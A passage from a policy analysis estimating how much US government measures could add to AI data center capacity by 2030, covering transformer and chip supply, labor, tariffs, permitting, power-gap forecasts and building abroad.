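The Virginia plant has little slack in its schedule. Hitachi planned to start construction before the end of 2025, but Hitachi Energy (2026) didn't announce the groundbreaking until June 29, 2026. A company spokesman told the trade publication Manufacturing Dive that the plant wouldn't reach full production right away.

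New transformer factories also need parts and materials. Patel (2026) reports in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* that buyers in September 2026 waited two years for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's tank wall. Only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel for transformer cores. If bushings or steel run short, another assembly plant will not increase transformer output.

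### From chipmaking machines to finished AI chips

An AI chip depends on four kinds of factory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it sells fewer than 50 a year. Chipmakers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, use the machines to produce processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then mounts the processors and memory side by side so that data can move quickly between them.

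Memory is the stage of chip production in shortest supply. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. That December, Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several key customers wanted. One gigawatt can run 330,000 Blackwell chips, which need eight stacks of memory each, or about 2.6 million in total. A gigabyte of this stacked memory takes up about three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less for phones and computers.

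The main shortage in 2023 and 2024 was in chip packaging, but TSMC has expanded packaging capacity quickly. Companies can usually add packaging lines faster than chip factories because the lines use simpler machines.

The table shows how long new American plants take, based on company schedules from early 2026.

| Plant | Product | Construction began | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first in Arizona | Processors | 2021 | Late 2024 |
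| TSMC's second in Arizona | Processors | 2022 | Second half of 2027 |
| Micron's first new plant in Idaho | Memory | 2022 | Mid-2027 |
| Amkor's plant in Arizona | Packaging | 2025 | Early 2028 |
| Micron's plant in New York | Memory | 2026 | 2030 or later |

TSMC took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory from groundbreaking to production. At that pace, a company that won a subsidy in 2026 and broke ground in January 2027 would start production in mid-2030. At twice that pace, it would start in the fall of 2028. Each wafer then takes three to four months to process, and the chips still need to be packaged, tested and installed. Early production also includes more faulty chips, so few would reach data centers before 2029 even on the faster schedule.

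A subsidy increases chip production sooner if the factory already has an empty clean room, because the company then needs only machines, workers and time to tune the process. But ASML and other toolmakers have queues for their machines, and machines that go to one chipmaker are not available to another.

### Electricians, line workers and engineers

Estimates of the labor shortage vary because they measure different things, and none measures the shortage on AI projects specifically. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated in January 2026 that US construction would need 349,000 workers that year on top of normal hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings a year for electricians through 2034, but most of these will replace workers who retire or change jobs. A study by the engineering society IEEE and the consultancy Kearney estimated that the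 world would need 450,000 to 1.5 million more power engineers by 2030.

Training times are easier to establish, and they leave little room before the deadline.

| Occupation | Usual training | Qualified, if they start in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Apprenticeship of 4 to 5 years | 2031 or early 2032 |
| Line worker | Apprenticeship of about 3.5 to 4 years | Mid-2030 to early 2031 |
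| Power engineer | 4-year degree, then about 4 years of experience for a license | About 2035 |

Apprentice electricians do useful work long before they qualify, but they need supervision, so the number of experienced electricians limits how many can start. In April 2025, Trump ordered a plan to reach one million new apprentices a year across all trades. Even if the plan succeeds, most of the extra electricians will finish their training after 2030.

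A data center company can attract electricians from other states within weeks by paying more and covering travel and overtime, but housing projects, hospitals and utilities then lose those workers. Developers can also order electrical rooms that factories have already wired and tested, which reduces the work on site and lets each electrician install more equipment.

Immigration policy affects construction and factories. Immigrants make up about a quarter of US construction workers. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 28 percent of firms said immigration enforcement had affected them directly or indirectly in the previous six months. Losing workers in other trades can delay a project even if no electricians leave, because electricians can't wire a building until those workers have finished the concrete and walls.

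In September 2025, immigration officers detained about 475 people at a Hyundai and LG battery plant under construction in Georgia. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of them there to install equipment, and Hyundai expected a delay of at least two to three months. Transformer and chip factories also often rely on foreign specialists to install equipment. The same month, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign engineers.

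Supporters of tighter rules argue that such rules push employers to train Americans and pay them more. That may work over a decade, but an apprentice who starts because of a 2026 policy can't replace an experienced specialist in 2028.

### Tools that add output and tools that reorder the queue

| Tool | Effect during a shortage | Extra output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and grants to factories | Pay for new production lines | Some, if companies start soon |
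| Purchase guarantees | Reduce the risk of expanding | Some, if companies start soon |
| Priority orders | Move one buyer ahead of others | None |
| Stockpiles | Take equipment off the market at first | Little or none |

**Loans and guarantees.** A guarantee would suit turbine makers better than a low-interest loan, because they can raise money easily and worry more about what happens when the boom ends. The government could promise to pay for part of a new production line's output if orders fell below a set level in the 2030s. Taxpayers would pay nothing if demand held up, but they could end up owning unneeded turbines if it collapsed.

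Virginia is giving Hitachi's South Boston plant $29.4 million, about 6 percent of its cost, according to Graham's *Hitachi expanding local production facility, adding 825 new jobs*. The county has also donated 10 acres near the site for housing, and a state grant will speed up construction of 96 homes for workers, according to VEDP (2025), the state's economic development agency. The housing may matter as much as the $29.4 million, since a factory in a small town can't hire 825 people unless they have somewhere to live.

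The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government two powers. Under Title I, it can require a company to fill certain orders first. Under Title III, it can lend money and make or guarantee purchases to expand production. President Biden authorized the use of Title III for transformers in June 2022, but Congress set aside little money for it. Average waits for power transformers rose from about 78 weeks in early 2022 to 127 weeks in late 2023, according to Wood Mackenzie.

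Title I could help AI companies quickly. If a factory makes 20 GW of turbines a year and the government moves 2 GW of data center orders to the front of the queue, those data centers get their turbines sooner and other customers wait about five weeks longer. If the other customers are utilities replacing old plants, the grid may have less power available for the next data center.

Reordering deliveries can sometimes help, because some equipment goes to projects that aren't ready for it. If a transformer would sit in a yard for a year, giving it to a data center that is otherwise finished lets that site start computing a year sooner, with little harm to the first buyer. An agency would need reliable information about both projects to decide this. Companies can sometimes do the same by trading places in the queue, and they have a strong financial reason to.

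The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion for Arizona and Micron about $6.1 billion for Idaho and New York. The act also created a 25 percent tax credit. Trump's 2025 tax law raised the credit to 35 percent but kept the requirement to begin construction by the end of 2026. Without an extension, companies that decide to build after that would miss the credit.

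These subsidies clearly affect where companies build factories. Their effect on the world's supply of chips is less certain, since TSMC and Micron might have built similar factories elsewhere. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already awarded. The deal didn't by itself pay for any new production line.

In 2024, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, recommended a reserve of transformers with the government as buyer of last resort. A reserve can help utilities restore power sooner after a storm or an attack, but if the government fills it during a shortage, it competes with utilities for the same transformers. The recommendation would increase supply more if it led utilities to accept a few standard designs, because a factory can make more transformers when it doesn't have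 to redesign each one.

### Tariffs and limits on foreign equipment

Tariffs can worsen a shortage that other policies are meant to relieve. Trump raised the duty on most imported steel to 50 percent in June 2025 and put the same rate on many semi-finished copper products that August. Both metals go into transformers, including American-made ones. If a $5 million transformer contains $1 million of imported steel, a 50 percent duty adds $500,000, or 10 percent of the price.

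An AI company would gladly pay that. The larger risk is that foreign manufacturers send scarce equipment to other countries, or that utilities lose time looking for new suppliers. Wood Mackenzie warned in 2025 that tariffs could undo a small improvement in waiting times. Turbine makers have absorbed the cost so far. Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn* put the cost of US tariffs to Siemens Energy at €100 million in August 2025, when the company reported a quarterly net profit of €697 million.

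The government has treated chips more leniently. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those imported for US data centers. A broader tariff without that exemption would apply to the most expensive part of a data center.

An import ban is more serious than a tariff because buyers can't pay to get around it. New US restrictions on foreign-made grid equipment could disrupt trade that has totaled more than $22 billion since 2025, according to *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026). American factories supply about a fifth of the country's large power transformers. If the restrictions blocked a tenth of transformer imports, those factories would have to raise output by about 40 percent to fill the gap.

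There is a reasonable security case for accepting some of this cost. The Climate Leadership Council, a US policy group, says Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets disrupted American production lines in 2025. It warns that China could similarly restrict transformer parts, including those used in equipment from other countries. Mexico supplies 34 percent of US transformer imports by value, but switching from Chinese to Mexican equipment would reduce the risk only if the Mexican factories had other sources of parts. A restriction would do much less harm if it began after new American plants opened than if it began during the shortage.

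### A factory expansion decided in January 2027

Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to build a factory that can make 10 GW of large transformers a year. Hitachi expects to take about three years from announcing its Virginia plant to starting production, and on the same schedule this factory would start production in January 2030. The company would spend the first year designing the factory, getting permits and ordering machines, and the next two years building it. It would have to hire and train several hundred workers during 2029, before the factory had any sales.

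The table assumes that production rises steadily and that shipping, installing and testing a transformer takes six months.

| Quarter of 2030 | Share of full production | Transformers made | In service by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.25 GW | 0.25 GW |
| Second | 25% | 0.63 GW | 0.63 GW |
| Third | 50% | 1.25 GW | 0 |
| Fourth | 75% | 1.88 GW | 0 |
| Total | | 4 GW | 0.88 GW |

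Electricity for a new data center passes through at least two of these transformers, one at the power plant and one at the site. The 0.88 GW would therefore support only about 0.4 GW of data centers, enough for roughly 145,000 Blackwell chips. If construction ran six months late, the factory would contribute nothing by the deadline.

An extension to an existing factory would do better, even if it were much smaller. Suppose it adds 2.5 GW a year, a quarter of the new factory's output, but takes 18 months because the company already has the building, managers and trained workers. Production would start in July 2028 and reach its full rate a year later. By mid-2030, the extension would have made 3.5 GW of transformers, enough for about 1.75 GW of data centers, or four times as much as the new factory could support by the end of the year.

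Other customers will want these transformers too. Wood Mackenzie thinks data centers could buy 40 percent of all electrical equipment. If they bought the same share of these transformers, the new factory would support about 0.2 GW of data centers by the end of 2030 and the extension about 0.7 GW.

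## Estimates of how much policy could add by 2030

US government measures since January 2025 could add roughly 0 to 25 GW of data center capacity by the end of 2030, and the lower half of that range is more likely. This is a rough calculation from figures in the earlier sections, not a published forecast. It compares the capacity running on December 31, 2030, with what companies would have built under the rules of January 2025. Most published studies instead examine whether the country will have enough electricity for AI.

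### Two views of the power shortage

In a 2025 study that received funding from OpenAI, CSIS called electricity the tightest limit on US computing. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it found that developers could bring more than 80 GW of data centers online by 2030. The biggest risk to that forecast was that the power sector might not be able to serve them.

CSIS's argument focuses on the hours when the grid is most strained. US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth was wind and solar, while dependable coal plants closed. The capacity that grid operators can count on at peak hours therefore hardly changed. This did little harm while demand was flat. Now, CSIS argues, the country has almost no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs another gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region. It expects projects already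 under development to meet nearly all the growth in demand through 2030, which leaves little time for new policy to add plants.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that the shortage is much easier to overcome. It expects US AI to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and tests whether the country could supply 100 GW. Americans built few power plants for decades because they didn't need more electricity, so the slow growth in supply doesn't prove that they can't build faster. AI chips also cost about ten times as much as the power to run them, so a company could pay triple the price for electricity and still spend far more on chips. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages would add "months — but not years" to construction.

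| Source of power | Epoch AI's figure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | More than 200 GW of turbines made worldwide by 2030 | GE Vernova is taking orders for 2031 and 2032 |
| Solar | 200 GW built in five years, counted as 40 GW for data centers | 27 GW added in 2025, with tax credits ending for most new projects |
| Flexible demand | 76 to 126 GW, from the Duke study | Service approved in SPP, with most other operators' rules awaiting a decision |

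The gas figure needs the largest reduction. Epoch AI noted that the three main turbine makers get 20 to 40 percent of their revenue from the United States. If the country receives the same share of their turbines, it will get 40 to 80 GW, or 32 to 64 GW after allowing for plants that fail at peak hours. Utilities will use part of that to replace old plants.

Smaller turbines based on jet engines can partly avoid the queue. Epoch AI found that they can take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for large, efficient plants. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that xAI had installed eight generators in Mississippi that were made from aircraft engines.

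The estimates differ most on flexible demand. CSIS counts the power available in the hours of the year when the grid is most strained, while Epoch AI also counts the spare power in all the other hours, so both can be right. How much of that spare power data centers can use depends on whether utilities will connect those that agree to cut their demand when the grid is strained. Regulators have a lot of influence over this decision, so policy may achieve more here than in power plant construction. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, similarly argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them.

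### How the two views held up in 2026

**Delayed sites.** The data company Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 GW of large data centers due to open in 2026, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. It also found that 26 percent of the capacity expected in 2025 was late. In July, the research firm Currence estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would be delayed, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

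Analysts at SemiAnalysis think such figures exaggerate the problem. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for leased sites. They say two of those companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Most of the missing capacity was early proposals that had no realistic chance of opening in 2026.

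SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them. But it checks construction with satellite images, which are better evidence than a developer's announced opening date. Its findings support Epoch AI for sites that were due in 2026.

Some later projects have had much longer delays. Oracle planned to deliver the first part of a campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. The project included two gas plants, each expected to emit just under 250 tons of pollution a year, the level that would require a major air permit. State regulators found that one of them could emit 521 tons. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which produce much less pollution but still need a new gas pipeline.

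New Mexico had already refused in March to let the pipeline cross state land. In May, FERC opened a full review after the developers failed to get a historic preservation clearance in time. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power to 2029. Xinhua reports that Oracle has warned the developer it will postpone payments if the site isn't running on time in 2028.

At Oracle's 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin, a restarted approval process for a power line could delay full power until October 2028 or spring 2029, according to Li in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*. The Wisconsin and New Mexico cases both support CSIS's emphasis on access to power. The New Mexico delay is longer than the "months" Epoch AI expected, although one campus isn't enough to establish the typical delay.

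AI companies have shown that they will pay more to get data centers running sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of an AI data center's annual revenue. A 100 MW site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a 1 GW site would earn about $6 billion in a quarter. At the average US industrial price of 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, that quarter's electricity would cost about $0.2 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a quarter's delay would lose about $10 billion in revenue, though his company benefits when customers hurry to install chips.

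Epoch AI was therefore right that high prices wouldn't stop data center construction. But customers are paying about 50 percent more for GE Vernova's turbines and still have to wait several years for them.

In April 2026, the Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in Abilene and planned to have more than 9 GW across its US sites by 2029, according to Epoch AI. It would have to add about 2.4 GW a year to reach that total by the end of 2029. Six more sites were under construction, so a large increase is plausible, but Stargate has delivered too little so far to show whether it can meet that schedule.

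### Forecasts of the gap in 2028 and 2030

The investment bank Morgan Stanley has published several estimates of the gap between the power US data center developers want and the power they can get. The table combines figures from Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*, Lichtenberg's *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (2026), 金融界's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026).

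| Estimate | Period | Gap | Supply already subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | By 2028 | 49 GW | Available access to power |
| August 2026 | 2026 to 2028 | 38 GW | None from new fast options, such as on-site gas |
| October 2026 | 2026 to 2029 | 77 GW | Grid capacity and generating equipment already bought |
| October 2026 | By 2028 | 32 GW | Possible gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear power |
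| October 2026 | By 2029 | About 72 GW | The same sources |

The estimates differ partly because they subtract different kinds of supply from demand. For example, Xinhua reported that Morgan Stanley expected data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and to be 70 GW short. Counting the gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects built for them reduced the gap to 33 GW. According to Li, the bank expects about 19 GW of new on-site gas turbines and engines and about 6 GW of fuel cells from 2026 to 2028. Companies are paying for most of this themselves, and many would do so without a change in federal policy.

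Developers who can't get electricity shrink, move or abandon projects, so a gap of 32 GW doesn't mean that 32 GW of finished data centers will sit without power. In November, Morgan Stanley expected only about 5 GW of US capacity to slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity* (2026).

Most forecasts for 2030 estimate demand but not the shortfall in supply. S&P Global expects US data centers to need 183.2 GW from the grid by then, up from the 117.1 GW it forecast in June 2025. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate a shortfall in *Moving bits instead of watts*. In their model, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data center capacity is still waiting for a connection in 2030, even after local grids expand and some sites build their own power plants. The same share of S&P Global's US figure would be 18 to 27 GW. The US share could be higher,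 because the US has more delayed capacity in the model than any other country.

None of these gaps measures the effect of the federal measures. Morgan Stanley assumes that the federal government will keep supporting construction, including through permitting reform, but sees the main constraint as local decisions that federal policy can't change. Smith and colleagues start from equipment shipments. Qu and colleagues compare nine climate policies, which change the mix of power plants, but they don't test faster permits or new connection rules.

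Forecasters also revise their figures by more than the policies are likely to add. S&P Global's forecast for 2030 rose by 66 GW in less than a year. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW in seven months (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Comparing the capacity built by 2030 with an old forecast is therefore a poor way to judge whether the policies worked.

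Comparing the growth rates of data center demand and the grid can also mislead, because the two start from very different totals. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that the insurance broker Howden found data center demand growing 19 percent a year and the grid growing 2 percent. Based on US electricity use in 2024, 19 percent growth in data center demand is about 36 terawatt-hours, while 2 percent growth across the power system is about 82. The shortage comes from where and when data centers need power, and from other customers' growing demand, more than from the difference between those two rates.

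### What each measure could add

A measure that saves time adds capacity at the end of 2030 only if it moves an opening from 2031 or later into 2030. If a faster review brings the New Mexico campus forward from 2029 to 2028, Oracle gets an extra year of computing, but the 2030 total stays the same. For projects that open at a steady rate, the gain is:

extra capacity at the end of 2030 = capacity added per year × share of projects helped × years saved

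S&P Global's forecast implies that US data centers will add about 24 GW of grid demand a year. Finishing every project a month sooner would therefore add about 2 GW by 2030.

The table applies this formula where it fits and uses figures from earlier sections for the other estimates. All the gigawatt estimates are rough and include data centers that do work besides AI.

| Measure | Delay removed | Low | High | Next limit | Confidence |
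|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible grid connections | 3 to 5 years of waiting for grid upgrades | 4 GW | 15 GW | Transformers, the building, chips | Low |
| Faster federal reviews and shorter lawsuits | Up to 30 months for a line or pipeline | 0 | 2 GW | Construction and equipment | Medium |
| Easier air permits for on-site gas | Up to 12 months | 0 | 3 GW | Turbines and pipelines | Low |
| Orders that keep old plants open | The wait for replacement plants | 0 | 4 GW | Courts and repairs | Low |
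| Support for nuclear power | About 12 months of licensing | 0 | 1 GW | Repairs, fuel and construction | Medium |
| Limits on solar and wind | None, since they add delay | −4 GW | 0 | Land and grid access | Low |
| **Total** | | **0** | **25 GW** | | Low |

**Flexible connections.** The low estimate assumes that new federal rules put 5 percent of the Duke study's 76 GW to use by the end of 2030, and the high estimate assumes 20 percent. These shares are judgments, because no grid operator has yet offered flexible connections to large data centers for long enough to provide better figures. Companies and states would have agreed to some flexible connections even without federal action.

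Long waits for equipment leave little time to spare before the end of 2030. If FERC approves PJM's plan in March 2027 and a developer then orders a transformer with a 128-week wait, it will arrive in about September 2029. With six months for installation and testing, the site could open in the spring of 2030. If the developer ordered a year later, the site would not open until the spring of 2031.

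**Reviews and air permits.** The high estimate for federal reviews assumes that a tenth of new capacity is waiting for a federally approved line or pipeline and that the reforms save a year. The estimate for air permits starts from Morgan Stanley's 19 GW of on-site gas in three years and assumes that every plant opens six months sooner. That assumption is generous, because many developers will still be waiting for turbines when they get their permits, and the existing workforce can install only about 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year, according to a CSIS estimate that Li cites.

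**Old plants and nuclear power.** The seven plants under emergency orders total 4.8 GW, or about 4 GW at PJM's rating for coal. The high estimate assumes that all seven stay open, run reliably and free other plants to supply data centers. The appeals court's ruling makes that unlikely. For nuclear power, the high estimate is the high total in the nuclear section minus the low total, because most of the low total comes from restarts that already had government loans or corporate buyers.

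**Solar and wind.** Developers canceled 13.1 GW of planned clean power in 2025, compared with 1.5 GW of fossil fuel plants (Taylor and Reolfi, *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, 2026). At PJM's ratings for solar and onshore wind, 13.1 GW counts as about 2 to 4 GW of dependable capacity. Clean power cancellations have been rising since 2022, so federal policy didn't cause all of those in 2025. But the estimate covers only one year and leaves out tariffs and immigration enforcement, so the overall effect of policy could be negative.

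The total leaves out three measures that would mostly help sites already counted in the table:

- Federal land could host up to 0.8 GW by 2030, the first phase at Portsmouth.
- Upgrades to existing lines could deliver up to 3 GW. This assumes that power crosses four upgraded lines on its way to a customer and that half of the 23 GW program is finished by 2030.
- Support for a transformer factory could supply equipment for up to 0.7 GW of data centers, the figure for the factory extension described earlier.

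Adding up the gigawatts from each policy would count the same site twice, because a data center on federal land still needs a grid connection, and one with a flexible connection still needs a transformer.

The lower half of the range is more likely because the high estimate would require FERC to approve the flexible services soon, utilities to offer them widely, and courts to let the old plants keep running. Even the full 25 GW would cover only about a third of the 72 GW gap that Morgan Stanley projects for 2029.

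An extra 25 GW would still be a large amount of computing, enough to run more than 8 million Blackwell chips at about 330,000 per gigawatt. If US AI would otherwise grow from about 18 GW at the end of 2025 to 100 GW in 2030, the extra 25 GW would equal about eight months of growth.

Local decisions could cancel out the gain. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned data centers, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, face new risks after the November 2026 elections. At the rate given in *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), only about 67 GW of that would open even without those risks. If local governments blocked a fifth of the 67 GW, the country would lose about 13 GW, unless the developers moved to other counties.

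### Building abroad

A company that can't get power in Ohio may build in Canada instead of waiting. In that case, a faster US connection would bring the data center to Ohio without adding to the world's total computing. The policy could still matter to the United States because the computing would be on its own territory, but it would do less for the company.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the value of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. They estimated the typical time from project approval to operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The United States ranked second in value, behind the UAE. It would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well, if its projects took a year longer, and would rise to first if they finished nine months sooner.

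The war between the United States and Iran could erase the UAE's lead. If the war delayed projects by six months and raised costs moderately, a UAE site would be worth about 1.7 percent less than an American one. A year's delay with higher insurance and construction costs would drop the UAE to sixth place. Some countries with plenty of money and energy may therefore be poor substitutes for the United States.

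Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of the US share of global computing from 60 percent to 55 percent, according to Li, but slow approvals in Europe and the risk of conflict in the Gulf limit how much computing can move abroad. The bank expects the world to have 316 GW of data center IT capacity in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). If computing is proportional to power, a five-point share of that capacity is about 16 GW, close to the most that flexible connections might add in the United States.

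### Moving the work to the power

Qu and colleagues studied how much delayed capacity could move to places with more available power. Their model covers 149 countries and places new data centers where energy, water, land and fiber-optic cables are available. Work that needs a quick response must finish its round trip within 100 milliseconds:

0.010 × 1.2 × distance in kilometers + 5 ≤ 100

The first number is the round-trip delay per kilometer of fiber, the second allows for indirect cable routes, and the 5 milliseconds are for processing. The maximum distance is about 7,900 kilometers, so a data center in Norway could serve users in New York. Data centers for AI training can be even farther away.

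In the model, moving the work would let more than 95 percent of the delayed capacity open in 2030. Of the capacity that moves, 45 to 47 percent comes from the United States. Canada receives 47 percent of the total if demand grows slowly, but only 29 percent if it grows quickly, because its best sites fill up.

This estimate is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The model selects the best sites for 2030, but a company that starts planning in 2027 would still have to find land, win local approval and order transformers. The model also moves some capacity to China, where US export rules would keep out the most advanced American chips. The result shows that energy, land and cables exist for much of the delayed capacity, but companies may not be able to get access to them in four years.

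### Splitting a training run across sites

A company can also train one model at several data centers, which each do part of the work and exchange updates. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to need 4 to 16 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, and few places could supply that much power to one campus. A separate Epoch AI study describes how a company could split a 10 GW run among about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need roughly 830 MW, which is less than the New Carlisle campus already uses.

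Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the total power it needs, and it requires fast network links and software to coordinate the sites. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first and turn to distributed training later. Serving users is easier to spread out, because separate sites can answer separate requests.

Smaller sites may also face less local resistance. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley found that opposition grows faster than a project's size and recommended staying below regulatory thresholds where possible. An 830 MW site is still far above the 20 to 100 MW thresholds the bank cites. But if distributed training works well, a government could help AI companies more by speeding up many ordinary grid connections than by preparing a few very large campuses.
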